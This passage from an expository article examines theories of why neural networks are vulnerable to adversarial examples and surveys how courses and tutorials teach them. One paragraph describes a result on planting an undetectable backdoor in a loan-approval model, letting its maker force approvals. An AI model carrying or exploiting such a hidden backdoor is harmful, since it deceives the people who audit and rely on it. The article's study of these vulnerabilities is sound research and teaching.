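Let $u$ be this sum, rescaled to length 1. The attacker gives each image a random new label $y'_n$ and adds $\varepsilon y'_n u$ to it. A second network trained on the results also behaves like a weighted sum of its training images. If all the weights $\lambda_n$ are equal, its score for a new image $z$ is proportional to

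$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} y'_n\,(x_n + \varepsilon y'_n u)\cdot z \;=\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} y'_n\, x_n \cdot z \;+\; N\varepsilon\, u\cdot z$$

The first term on the right comes from the visible pictures. Their labels are random, so their contributions mostly cancel. In the second term, each new label is multiplied by itself, which gives 1, so every perturbation pushes the score in the same direction. With enough images, the second term usually determines the answer, and the second network gives the same answer as the first. The main exceptions are test images that strongly resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

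The theorem's conditions are far from those of real training. It requires the training images to be so close to perpendicular to one another that they cannot outnumber the input values in each image, but CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many images as input values. The perturbation budget that the proof allows also shrinks as the training set grows.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) removed both restrictions in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*. Their second proof holds for any source of data and any budget, but it requires a very wide hidden layer. Training such a network barely changes the individual weights, so nearly every hidden unit stays on or off for the same inputs as at the start, which makes the network simple enough to analyse. The required width grows with the square of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, this means more than nine million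 units before any constant factors. On simple artificial data with 100 input values, about 100 units were enough in practice.

The wide-network theorem guarantees that the two networks agree on a test input if an approximate score for each network is far enough from zero and the two scores have the same sign. The first requirement is easier to meet when there are more input values. Longer training, more images or a larger budget also help, but only up to a point.

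Both theorems compare the second network's predictions with the first's, not with the true labels. This matters for Wallace's objection that the relabelling experiment copies one network into another. In one experiment, Kumano and colleagues trained a network on random noise with random labels, then trained a second network only on other noise images that carried the first network's perturbations. With enough input values and enough images, the second network recovered 99% of the original labels. As in Wallace's test with random points, the perturbations must have carried what the first network had memorised. The proofs show how a perturbation can hold so much information about the training set. Whether that information helps with new photographs depends on the data and on what the first network learned from them.

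On real images, Kumano and colleagues closely reproduced the result for fixed labels, with 42.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 43.7% in 2019. With random labels, accuracy was 77.1%, and still 54.9% when the perturbations changed only a few pixels. When they put the perturbations on random noise instead of real images, accuracy was about 28% on MNIST and no better than guessing on CIFAR-10.

None of this explains why the first network relies on non-robust features more than robust ones. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, on data constructed to contain both kinds, a two-layer convolutional network mainly learns the non-robust features under ordinary training and the robust features under adversarial training.

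### Features that share space

In August 2025, Gorton and Lewis published another reply to the 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores what it has learned. Unlike the MIT group, they use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's internal values that stands for some property of the input, such as fur or a wheel.

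A layer with 20 internal values can represent at most 20 features along perpendicular directions. But most features are absent from any one image, so a network can store many more than 20 if their directions overlap a little. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, in which activating one feature slightly changes the values the network computes for others.

A small example shows how an attacker can use this. Suppose an input consists of four numbers, $a_1$ to $a_4$, which measure the evidence for four classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has only two internal values, so it gives the classes the directions

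$$(1,0),\quad (0,1),\quad (-1,0),\quad (0,-1)$$

The internal values are then $(a_1 - a_3,\; a_2 - a_4)$. The first is the network's score for class 1, the second is its score for class 2, and the other two scores are the negatives of these.

| | Evidence for the four classes | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original input | 1.00, 0.80, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| attacked input | 0.93, 0.87, 0.07, 0 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

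No number has changed by more than 0.07, and class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now outputs class 2. The attack works because raising the evidence for class 3 lowers the score for class 1. If the four directions were perpendicular, the attacker would have to change the numbers by more than 0.1, and class 2 would then be the right answer.

The attacker gains little here because each direction overlaps with only one other. In general, if an attacker changes each feature $i$ by $\delta_i$, interference changes the reading of a target feature by

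$$\sum_i \delta_i\, (f_i \cdot f_{\text{target}})$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1. If 100 features shared 20 dimensions evenly, a typical overlap would be about 0.2. Changing each of the other 99 features by only 0.05, with the right signs, could then shift the reading of the target by about 1, which is as much as fully activating it. This is Goodfellow's arithmetic again, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels. Networks learn thresholds that filter out the small amounts of interference in ordinary images, but an attacker can add up enough to exceed them. The errors can also build up from layer to layer.

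### Interventions in both directions

Gorton and Lewis tested this on a toy model that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. They trained 30 versions, varying how often each feature was present from always to 10% of the time. When features are rarer, the model stores more of them in the same space. In these models, an attack 10% as long as the average input caused larger reconstruction errors.

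The one exception to the trend was that vulnerability dropped when the model arranged its features in opposite pairs, as in the example with four classes. Each feature then interferes with only one other, which may have left less interference for the attack to exploit. So vulnerability depends on the arrangement of the features as well as their number.

They then reversed the experiment by training models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. For the same data, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. It also cut average interference by about half in the models they examined in detail.

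An earlier toy experiment of this kind, from 2022, drew criticism on an online forum. One objection was that making features rarer also makes the model learn more of them. An attacker then has more features to exploit, which could explain the correlation between superposition and vulnerability even if superposition doesn't cause vulnerability. The adversarial training experiment partly answers this objection because superposition fell while the data stayed the same, but adversarial training could reduce vulnerability and superposition separately.

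The critic also pointed out that the measure of features per dimension adds up squared weights, so in many networks, doubling the weights would quadruple the measure without changing any prediction. As a commenter replied, the toy model uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so it can't rescale them freely. A third objection was that deep, narrow networks have turned out to be more robust than shallow, wide ones, even though narrow layers should have more superposition. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a deep network can spread its features over more layers.

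Gorton and Lewis ran a test on real networks, using ResNet-18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Because nobody can count the features in such a network directly, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's internal values from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of features. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and have no other explanation for it. One plausible alternative is that adversarial training makes the internal values vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap.

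Attacked images also activated more dictionary features than clean ones. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 to 351 under PGD but only to 128 under FGSM, although FGSM can fool ordinary networks too. The published counts don't include a comparison with random noise of the same size, which would have helped show whether the extra features come from the attack or from any unusual input.

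Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the main gap in their case is that they couldn't set superposition directly in a real network. They could test whether robustness affects superposition but not the reverse, so they can't say how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

### Narrowing a layer on purpose

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) partly avoided this problem by inserting a narrow layer just before a network's final decision. The layer forces the directions for different classes to overlap.

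They began with a toy task like the four-class example, where they could compute the right answer after any attack. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations that PGD found were close to those the overlaps predicted. Let $W$ be the matrix that maps inputs to the narrow layer, and let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the directions for the correct class and the wrong one. The best $\ell_2$ perturbation is then proportional to

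$$W^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

The cosine similarity between this prediction and the actual attack was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A similarity of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and random directions gave about 0. An independent group has since reproduced the main toy results.

Results on the same task may explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features were independent, each network arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to occur together, all the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. So correlations in the data can determine which features overlap in the network. Different training methods might also lead to different arrangements, which could explain why attacks transfer poorly between them, but nobody has tested this on the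 networks of Li and colleagues.

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the overlaps could predict an attack's side effects in vision transformers, a common kind of image network. One such side effect is making a truck look less like a horse while turning it into a car. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with a layer of 2 dimensions, but 0.16 with 10, one for each class. Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As it reduced the number of dimensions the network actually used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This form of regularisation may make networks less robust, although Tanay and Griffin had hoped that better regularisation would make them more robust.

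These correlations describe the form of successful attacks, not how easy they are. Attacks still succeeded with 10 dimensions, where the overlap between classes predicted little about them. Those attacks might have succeeded because of superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't control, or for some other reason. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

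### Features, bugs and capacity

Superposition can combine the two sides of the 2019 debate. The features that an attacker activates can be real and useful, and Gorton and Lewis use this to explain why a second network can learn from the perturbations. The features' effect on an unrelated class is a bug, because it comes from how the network stores them. The perturbations that Nakkiran built to fool only one network would fit this account if they exploited overlaps between features that other networks don't share.

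The account also predicts that robustness uses up capacity. A ResNet-18 represents each ImageNet picture with 512 values before classifying it into one of 1,000 classes, so the directions for the classes can't all be perpendicular. To remove the overlap, the network would have to store fewer features or have more dimensions. The resulting trade-off between accuracy and robustness holds only for a network of a fixed size, although Gorton and Lewis call it "fundamental and unavoidable". A larger network could keep all its features with less overlap, so in principle it could be both accurate and robust. A larger network wouldn't help in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, because there the conflict is in the data.

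In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network classifiers*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) also blame the network, but for using too few features. In their simplest example, each of $d$ random points in $d$ dimensions is its own class. A linear network learns to output 1 for the right class and 0 for all the others. To output 0 at the other $d-1$ points, the weights for a class must be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves a single direction. Only a tiny part of the input lies along that direction, and an attacker needs to change little more than that part to change the network's answer.

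With 3,072 dimensions, each point is about 55 from the origin, but a perturbation of length about 2 is typically enough to change the network's answer. A classifier that picks the nearest training point can withstand almost any perturbation shorter than about 37. In general, with $d$ dimensions, the network's robustness can be as little as $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the best possible. The decision boundary is tilted much as it is in Tanay and Griffin's examples, here because the network has to fit so many classes exactly.

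Random points and idealised networks are limited support for a claim about the "root cause", although Gao and colleagues extend the theory to larger data sets and non-linear networks, and report that it matches experiments on trained networks. The theory implies nearly the opposite of Mądry's advice that a robust model has to ignore some useful features. In their example, the fragile pattern is part of a larger robust feature, and the network becomes robust by also using the rest of that feature, with nothing in the task forcing it to give up accuracy.

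## What textbooks, courses and code tutorials tell students

Teachers who present one explanation of adversarial examples as settled most often choose excessive linearity. Of the twenty teaching materials in the table below, six give this explanation, and only two of the six call it a hypothesis. The other four are Goodfellow's lectures, his textbook *Deep Learning*, and courses at Georgia Tech and the University of Southern California (USC). Seven of the twenty teach attacks or defences without explaining why adversarial examples exist. None cites anything newer than 2022 for a cause, so these students aren't yet taught the research on superposition.

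The twenty are not a representative sample. They are English-language materials that are free online, mostly from North American universities, plus the lectures already discussed. Some are included because they copy from one another, so copying may look more common than it is. The sample has only one textbook, *Deep Learning*, and no course on AI safety, so the comparison can't show what textbooks or AI safety courses usually teach.

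### Goodfellow's slides in later courses

In his Georgia Tech slides, Arulraj credits Goodfellow and lists "Why do they happen?" among the lecture's questions. Goodfellow had answered that question with two contrasting diagrams, one for overfitting and one for excessive linearity. In Arulraj's version, both are titled "Adversarial Examples from Overfitting". A student who only reads the slides will twice see overfitting given as the cause, though Goodfellow rejected that explanation, and will then see a slide on how linear modern networks are. Arulraj gave the lecture a few months after the features paper appeared, but his newest evidence is from 2017.

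Levine's slides for a 2021 Berkeley course, *Adversarial Examples*, also borrow from Goodfellow but are more careful. He presents overfitting as a hypothesis with three predictions: different models should have very different adversarial examples, simple models shouldn't have the problem, and decision boundaries near adversarial examples should be highly non-linear. He reports that the first two predictions are false and that the third appears to be false too.

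Levine then introduces the "linear models hypothesis", that networks are nearly linear locally and so extrapolate strangely when an input moves away from the data. In his summary he writes that there is "reason to believe" it, in combination with a difference between training and test data. This is a good way to teach an open question, though he scrutinizes linearity less than overfitting. He lists observations consistent with the hypothesis but no prediction that could have failed. By 2021 there was an obvious way to test it, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found that adversarial training makes networks more linear.

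Levine also cites the features paper, but he changes its claim. He calls adversarial examples "features of your learning algorithm" and says that networks use adversarial directions because this helps them get the right answer "on the training data". Ilyas and colleagues located the features in the data, and their main result was that these patterns also help classify new photographs. Relying on a pattern that helped only on the training data would be overfitting, an explanation Levine had just rejected.

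*Generalization and Adversarial Examples* (Guerzhoy, 2023) adapts these slides for a University of Toronto course and credits Levine and Goodfellow. It keeps the sentence about adversarial directions but omits the citation of the features paper. The sentence appears on a slide that begins with the linear hypothesis, so students can't tell that it comes from a different explanation.

*Trustworthy ML (from an optimization lens)* (Sharan, 2025), taught at USC, includes a slide titled "Linearity as a source of brittleness" that refers students to Goodfellow and colleagues for details. The words "a source" leave room for other causes, but nothing on the slide suggests that this one is disputed. In a table later in the same lecture, PGD does far more damage than FGSM to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which is evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis. The next lecture lists the students'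 observation that PGD is the stronger attack, but the slides don't connect it to linearity.

In that lecture, Sharan begins a part called "Understanding adversarial examples" with a 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues. A bank pays a company to train a model that decides who gets a loan. The company plants a backdoor in the model, which still behaves like an honestly trained one on almost every input. For any applicant, the company can compute a tiny change to the application, such as a different second decimal in the stated income, that makes the model approve the loan. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor who can only query the model cannot find any input on which it differs from the honestly trained one.

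The theorem shows that no amount of querying can establish that a model is free of adversarial examples, but it doesn't do much to explain why ordinary networks have them. It concerns examples that someone planted deliberately and that an outsider can't find. Ordinary adversarial examples appear without anyone intending them, and an attacker can often find one with a single gradient computation or by attacking a different network.

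### Unfamiliar inputs

Several teachers link adversarial examples to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Mądry and Kolter opened their NeurIPS tutorial with distribution shift as a general limitation of machine learning. Gu (2023), whose Umeå University slides *Adversarial Attacks* are based on that tutorial, writes that a shift can occur naturally or result from an attack. A 2021 Tulane University tutorial instead states as fact that attacks work because of distribution shift. In its account, models assume that training and test data have the same distribution, and a tiny change "can push an example out of the distribution", which makes it adversarial.

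Gokhale is less specific in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, slides for a course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. He lists adversarial examples alongside objects in strange poses, corrupted images and biased data sets as cases where the usual assumption about training and test data fails.

*Adversarial attacks*, a code tutorial in the University of Amsterdam's UvA DL Notebooks, gives a similar explanation but presents it as the most intuitive of "many possible explanations". It says that networks "don't know what they don't know". Even a large data set covers only a few points in the space of possible images, so nothing guarantees that a network will give a sensible answer for other images.

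None of these versions explains why adversarial perturbations fool a network when random noise of the same size rarely does. Random noise also produces an image unlike any in the training set, so unfamiliarity may be necessary for an adversarial example, but it clearly isn't enough.

The Amsterdam notebook also attributes networks' vulnerability to ReLU units, because their outputs have no upper limit and one very active unit could overpower the rest. This is close to Goodfellow's view, although his own list of vulnerable models includes decision trees, which have no such units. The notebook's most interesting explanation is in an earlier passage on transfer. A patch that makes one network classify 98.72% of images as pineapples also works on 65.28% of them with a network of a different architecture. The notebook attributes this to patterns in the shared training data that people wouldn't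 notice. That is essentially the features account, but the notebook doesn't cite the 2019 paper or mention these patterns again in its discussion of why networks are vulnerable.

Shafi (2026) also comes close to the features account in *Adversarial Attacks*, telling students that adversarial examples "suggest" that models learn statistical shortcuts instead of real understanding. "Suggest" is suitably cautious, but "shortcut" could mean a pattern that works only in one data set, which isn't what Ilyas and colleagues found.

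### An existence claim that needs no theorem

Chan told his Purdue students that all classifiers are vulnerable. Yu (2025) makes a similar-sounding claim in *Robustness*, slides for a University of Waterloo course. Under the title "Inevitable", he says that adversarial examples exist for any classifier that isn't constant. He adds that their ubiquity is surprising, but their existence is not.

The first line is almost trivially true. If you move in a straight line between two images that a classifier labels differently, the label has to change somewhere on the way, and two images on either side of that point can be as similar as you like. This shows only that some inputs are close to a boundary. The theorems in Chan's lecture concern the second line. They try to show that nearly all inputs are close to a boundary, which requires strong assumptions about the data. Yu doesn't explain why adversarial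 examples are ubiquitous, but his students do learn that this is the part that needs explaining.

He also gives them an exercise that connects robustness to ordinary statistics. In linear regression, let $X$ be a table with one row per example and one column per feature, let $y$ be the numbers to predict, and let $w$ be the weights. An attacker may add to each column $j$ any list of numbers $z_j$ with Euclidean length at most $\lambda$. The exercise is to prove that

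$$\min_w \max_{\|z_j\|_2 \le \lambda} \|(X+Z)w - y\|_2 \;=\; \min_w \Big(\|Xw-y\|_2 + \lambda \|w\|_1\Big)$$

The prediction errors shift by the attacker's change to column $j$ times $w_j$, so that change can increase the length of the error vector by at most $\lambda|w_j|$. The attacker reaches this maximum for all columns at once by pointing every change in the direction of the existing errors. The right-hand side is the square-root Lasso, a standard statistical method for keeping weights small.

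The sum of absolute weights also appears in Goodfellow's arithmetic, but this attacker alters the training measurements rather than a test image. The exercise suggests that a robust method can also be sensible for ordinary prediction. Yu's slides do not otherwise cover how robustness affects accuracy.

### Attacks without an explanation

The official PyTorch and TensorFlow tutorials on adversarial examples teach FGSM but don't explain why such examples exist. Many students use these software libraries to build networks. In the PyTorch tutorial, *Adversarial Example Generation*, Inkawhich (2018) attacks a network that classifies handwritten digits. Its accuracy falls from 99.12% on clean digits to 27.18% at a budget of 0.25 and 14.11% at 0.3. He writes that the attack exploits networks' gradients, which are "the way they learn". This explains how to find an adversarial example, but not why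 there is one so close to nearly every image.

TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* uses the fast gradient sign method to attack a photograph of a Labrador. It explains that the method finds how much each pixel contributes to the loss and then changes each pixel accordingly. Adding up these separate contributions makes sense only if the loss is roughly linear over the size of the change, but the tutorial never mentions this assumption.

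Jia (2024), in *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, slides for another USC course, does state it. He derives FGSM by approximating the model with a linear one near the image:

$$f(x+z) \approx f(x) + z \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

In Jia's example, the gradient's components are 1.2, −2.8, 0 and 2.3. To raise $f$, the attacker changes the inputs by $\varepsilon$, $-\varepsilon$, 0 and $\varepsilon$, which increases it by about $6.3\varepsilon$. Jia notes in his summary that the attack is optimal for a linear model but only approximate for a neural network.

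The derivation assumes much less than Goodfellow's hypothesis does. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region. The hypothesis is that a network stays approximately linear across the whole perturbation budget, and that this is why the attack succeeds. Jia uses the linear approximation without making either claim.

*Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vakanski, 2024), a set of slides for a University of Idaho course, covers many more attacks, but its outline has no item on causes. One of the attacks, DeepFool, shows where a linear approximation stops being enough. For a linear classifier, it moves an image straight to the nearest boundary and slightly past it. For a network, it has to recompute the linear approximation around the altered image after each step until the label changes.

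He also lists accuracies under attack that are relevant to the linearity hypothesis. On MNIST, accuracy is 54% under FGSM and 9% under PGD, which suggests that the network is far from linear. On ImageNet, the figures are 1% and 0%, so PGD could hardly lower accuracy further. The slide doesn't give the perturbation budgets, so this is weak evidence, but a teacher could use it for a good classroom question.

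A 2024 University of Pennsylvania lecture defines robustness as giving the same label to similar images, and calls a failure to do so a "bug". The two key publications it lists, by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues, predate the debate over whether adversarial examples are bugs or features. Students learn that the same adversarial example often fools networks with other architectures or training data, but the lecture doesn't explain why.

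*Trustworthy AI* (CS 5434, 2025) repeats Levine's list of facts about adversarial examples almost word for word, changing "It's not just for gibbons" to "It's not just for pigs", but omits his slides on overfitting and linearity. Of the four courses based on Goodfellow's slides, directly or through Levine, it is the most recent and the only one that leaves out Goodfellow's explanation.

*From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of the online notes for Mądry and Kolter's tutorial, discusses why adversarially trained networks resist attack, a slightly different question from why adversarial examples exist. The notes give "one potential answer", based on plots of the loss around a test image. The loss climbs quickly for an ordinary network but stays almost flat for the robust one. This is consistent with ordinary networks being too steep, but it doesn't explain how they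 become so.

### What students hear about the cost in accuracy

In the same notes, adversarial training on MNIST cuts the error under PGD from 70.8% to 2.8% and the error on clean digits from 1.06% to 0.85%. The notes call the second improvement "an artifact of the MNIST data set" and warn readers not to expect it in general. The warning is helpful, but "artifact" is too strong, since Goodfellow reported a similar small gain for news stories.

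Arulraj taught the opposite in the same year as Li's course. Arulraj's slides present adversarial training as a way to improve a model even when there is no attacker, use the news stories as the example, and don't mention any loss of accuracy.

Levine tells students that robustness "usually doesn't come for free" and that adversarial training lowers accuracy on the test set. Sharan lets his students find this out from a table of CIFAR-10 results:

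| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on FGSM examples | Trained on PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 95.2% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| attacked with FGSM | 32.7% | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| attacked with PGD | 3.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% |

The students also noticed that the network trained on FGSM examples does better on attacked images than on clean ones. Sharan attributes this to label leaking, an effect described by Kurakin and colleagues. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation in one simple step, so a network can learn to read the label from the perturbation. Anyone who followed the PyTorch tutorial's closing suggestion to defend the model against their own attacks could easily be misled, because training and testing with FGSM might show 95.1% accuracy for a network that PGD fools every time.

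CS 5434 shows a figure from the TRADES paper by Zhang and colleagues with the comment "We still don't know how to fix this!" Describing the loss of clean accuracy as a practical problem fits the evidence better than calling it a law. But the figure is from 2019, so it doesn't include later progress. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, from 2024, is almost nine points more accurate on clean images than the TRADES network listed there.

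Chen (2024) makes the firmest statement, writing on a slide about his own research that a benchmark of 18 ImageNet models "reveals a tradeoff in accuracy and robustness". The 2018 paper on that benchmark is titled *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* The slide doesn't mention the objection by Stutz and colleagues that the models differ in more than accuracy.

In the PyTorch and TensorFlow tutorials, the "trade-off" is one the attacker faces, since a larger budget fools the network more often but makes the perturbation easier to see. Inkawhich introduces it with the phrase "no free lunch", which Mądry had used for the defender's loss of accuracy. A student who has read both could easily think they describe the same trade-off.

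### Twenty materials compared

The table leaves out Chen, Gu, Shafi and the Tulane tutorial, which are relevant here only for single slides. The fourth column gives the year of the newest evidence for a cause, and the last column covers how robustness affects standard accuracy.

| Material | Explanation | Presented as | Newest evidence | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow's lectures, 2016–2017 | too linear | the cause | 2017 | can improve it |
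| *Deep Learning*, 2016 | too linear | a primary cause | 2014 | can improve it |
| Arulraj, 2019 | too linear, with a mislabelled diagram | the cause | 2017 | can improve it |
| Levine, 2021 | too linear, plus distribution shift and features | hypothesis | 2019 | usually lowers it |
| Guerzhoy, 2023 | too linear | hypothesis | 2017 | not in the slide text |
| Sharan, 2025 | linearity, then computational hardness | fact ("a source") | 2022 | lowers it on CIFAR-10 |
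| Chan, 2020 | high dimension | fact | 2018 | a trade-off |
| Yu, 2025 | none for ubiquity | existence as fact | none | not discussed |
| Mądry and Kolter, 2018 | training uses any correlation | theorem for constructed data | 2018 | a trade-off "can exist" |
| Mądry's MIT lectures, from 2018 | no adversary in training, later non-robust features | fact in the later lecture | 2019 | lowers it, in the later lecture |
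| Li, 2019 | four possibilities | open question | 2019 | left open |
| UvA DL Notebooks | unfamiliar inputs, unbounded ReLU outputs | possible explanations | none | not discussed |
| Gokhale, after 2024 | distribution shift | fact | none | not in the slides |
| *From adversarial examples to training robust models* | none | – | – | MNIST gain not expected elsewhere |
| Jia, 2024 | none | – | – | not discussed |
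| Pennsylvania lecture, 2024 | none | – | – | not discussed |
| Vakanski, 2024 | none in the outline | – | – | not in the outline |
| CS 5434, 2025 | none | – | – | a trade-off nobody can yet fix |
| Inkawhich, 2018, updated 2025 | none | – | – | only the attacker's trade-off |
| TensorFlow | none | – | – | only the attacker's trade-off |

Newer courses don't give newer explanations. Four of the materials from 2024 and 2025 give none, and Sharan's begins with an idea from 2014.

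### Why linearity lasts and explanations disappear

None of these teachers says why they included or omitted an explanation, so their reasons have to be inferred. Copying is the easiest reason to document. The most widely shared source is the tutorial by Mądry and Kolter. Gu based his slides on it, the Pennsylvania lecture and CS 5434 credit it, Sharan adapts its pictures, Gokhale repeats several of its opening slides, and the MIT notes from Mądry's 2018 course recommend it as further reading. It came out five months before the features paper, and most of what other teachers took from it concerns attacks and defences. A course built on it can therefore be technically sound but omit the main explanation Mądry later gave.

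Some instructors also reuse slides without credit. Gokhale and Vakanski both misspell Szegedy as "Szagedy" in the same reference and describe an attack on stop signs in the same words. One probably copied from the other, or both copied from a third course.

Code tutorials may keep old content because their maintainers check whether the code runs but don't revisit the text. Inkawhich wrote that accuracy drops by 25% between budgets of 0.15 and 0.2, and that the network reaches random guessing before 0.3. In the output now printed above that text, accuracy drops by 22 points and is 14.11% at 0.3, still above the 10% expected from guessing. Someone evidently reran the code without updating the description.

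Another likely reason is that some researchers teach their own results, as Goodfellow did with linearity, Mądry with features and Chen with the trade-off. Slides tend to omit a paper's qualifications. Ilyas and colleagues wrote that their findings "do not preclude" other causes, but Mądry's slide reads "adversarial examples arise from non-robust features in the data". The same sentence is the last heading in a listing of one of his talks, so it was not a slip in one lecture. Levine had no result of his own to defend in this debate, which may have made it easier for him to keep the word "hypothesis".

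The linearity explanation is also easier to teach. Sharan goes from linear models to FGSM in three slides, so his students get an explanation and an attack from the same few lines of algebra. To show them the evidence for the features account, he would have to run the relabelling experiment, which requires two trained networks. Teachers with only one lecture to spare may well choose linearity because they can derive it on a whiteboard.

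Other courses are for students who want to test or protect a system, and those students can do a lot without knowing why it is vulnerable. In *Evasion Attacks & Adversarial Examples*, Zhengxiong Li, who teaches computer security, gives 50 minutes of a session of about 145 to attack methods, and his timetable has no item on causes.

An attack exercise can also teach students about causes. Santurkar's MIT tutorial had students create adversarial perturbations in a notebook, much as the PyTorch tutorial does, and then use them to see which features a model relies on. In a Northeastern University course, Harsh Chaudhari gave a class presentation on the features paper, so students could compare its claims with its experiments.
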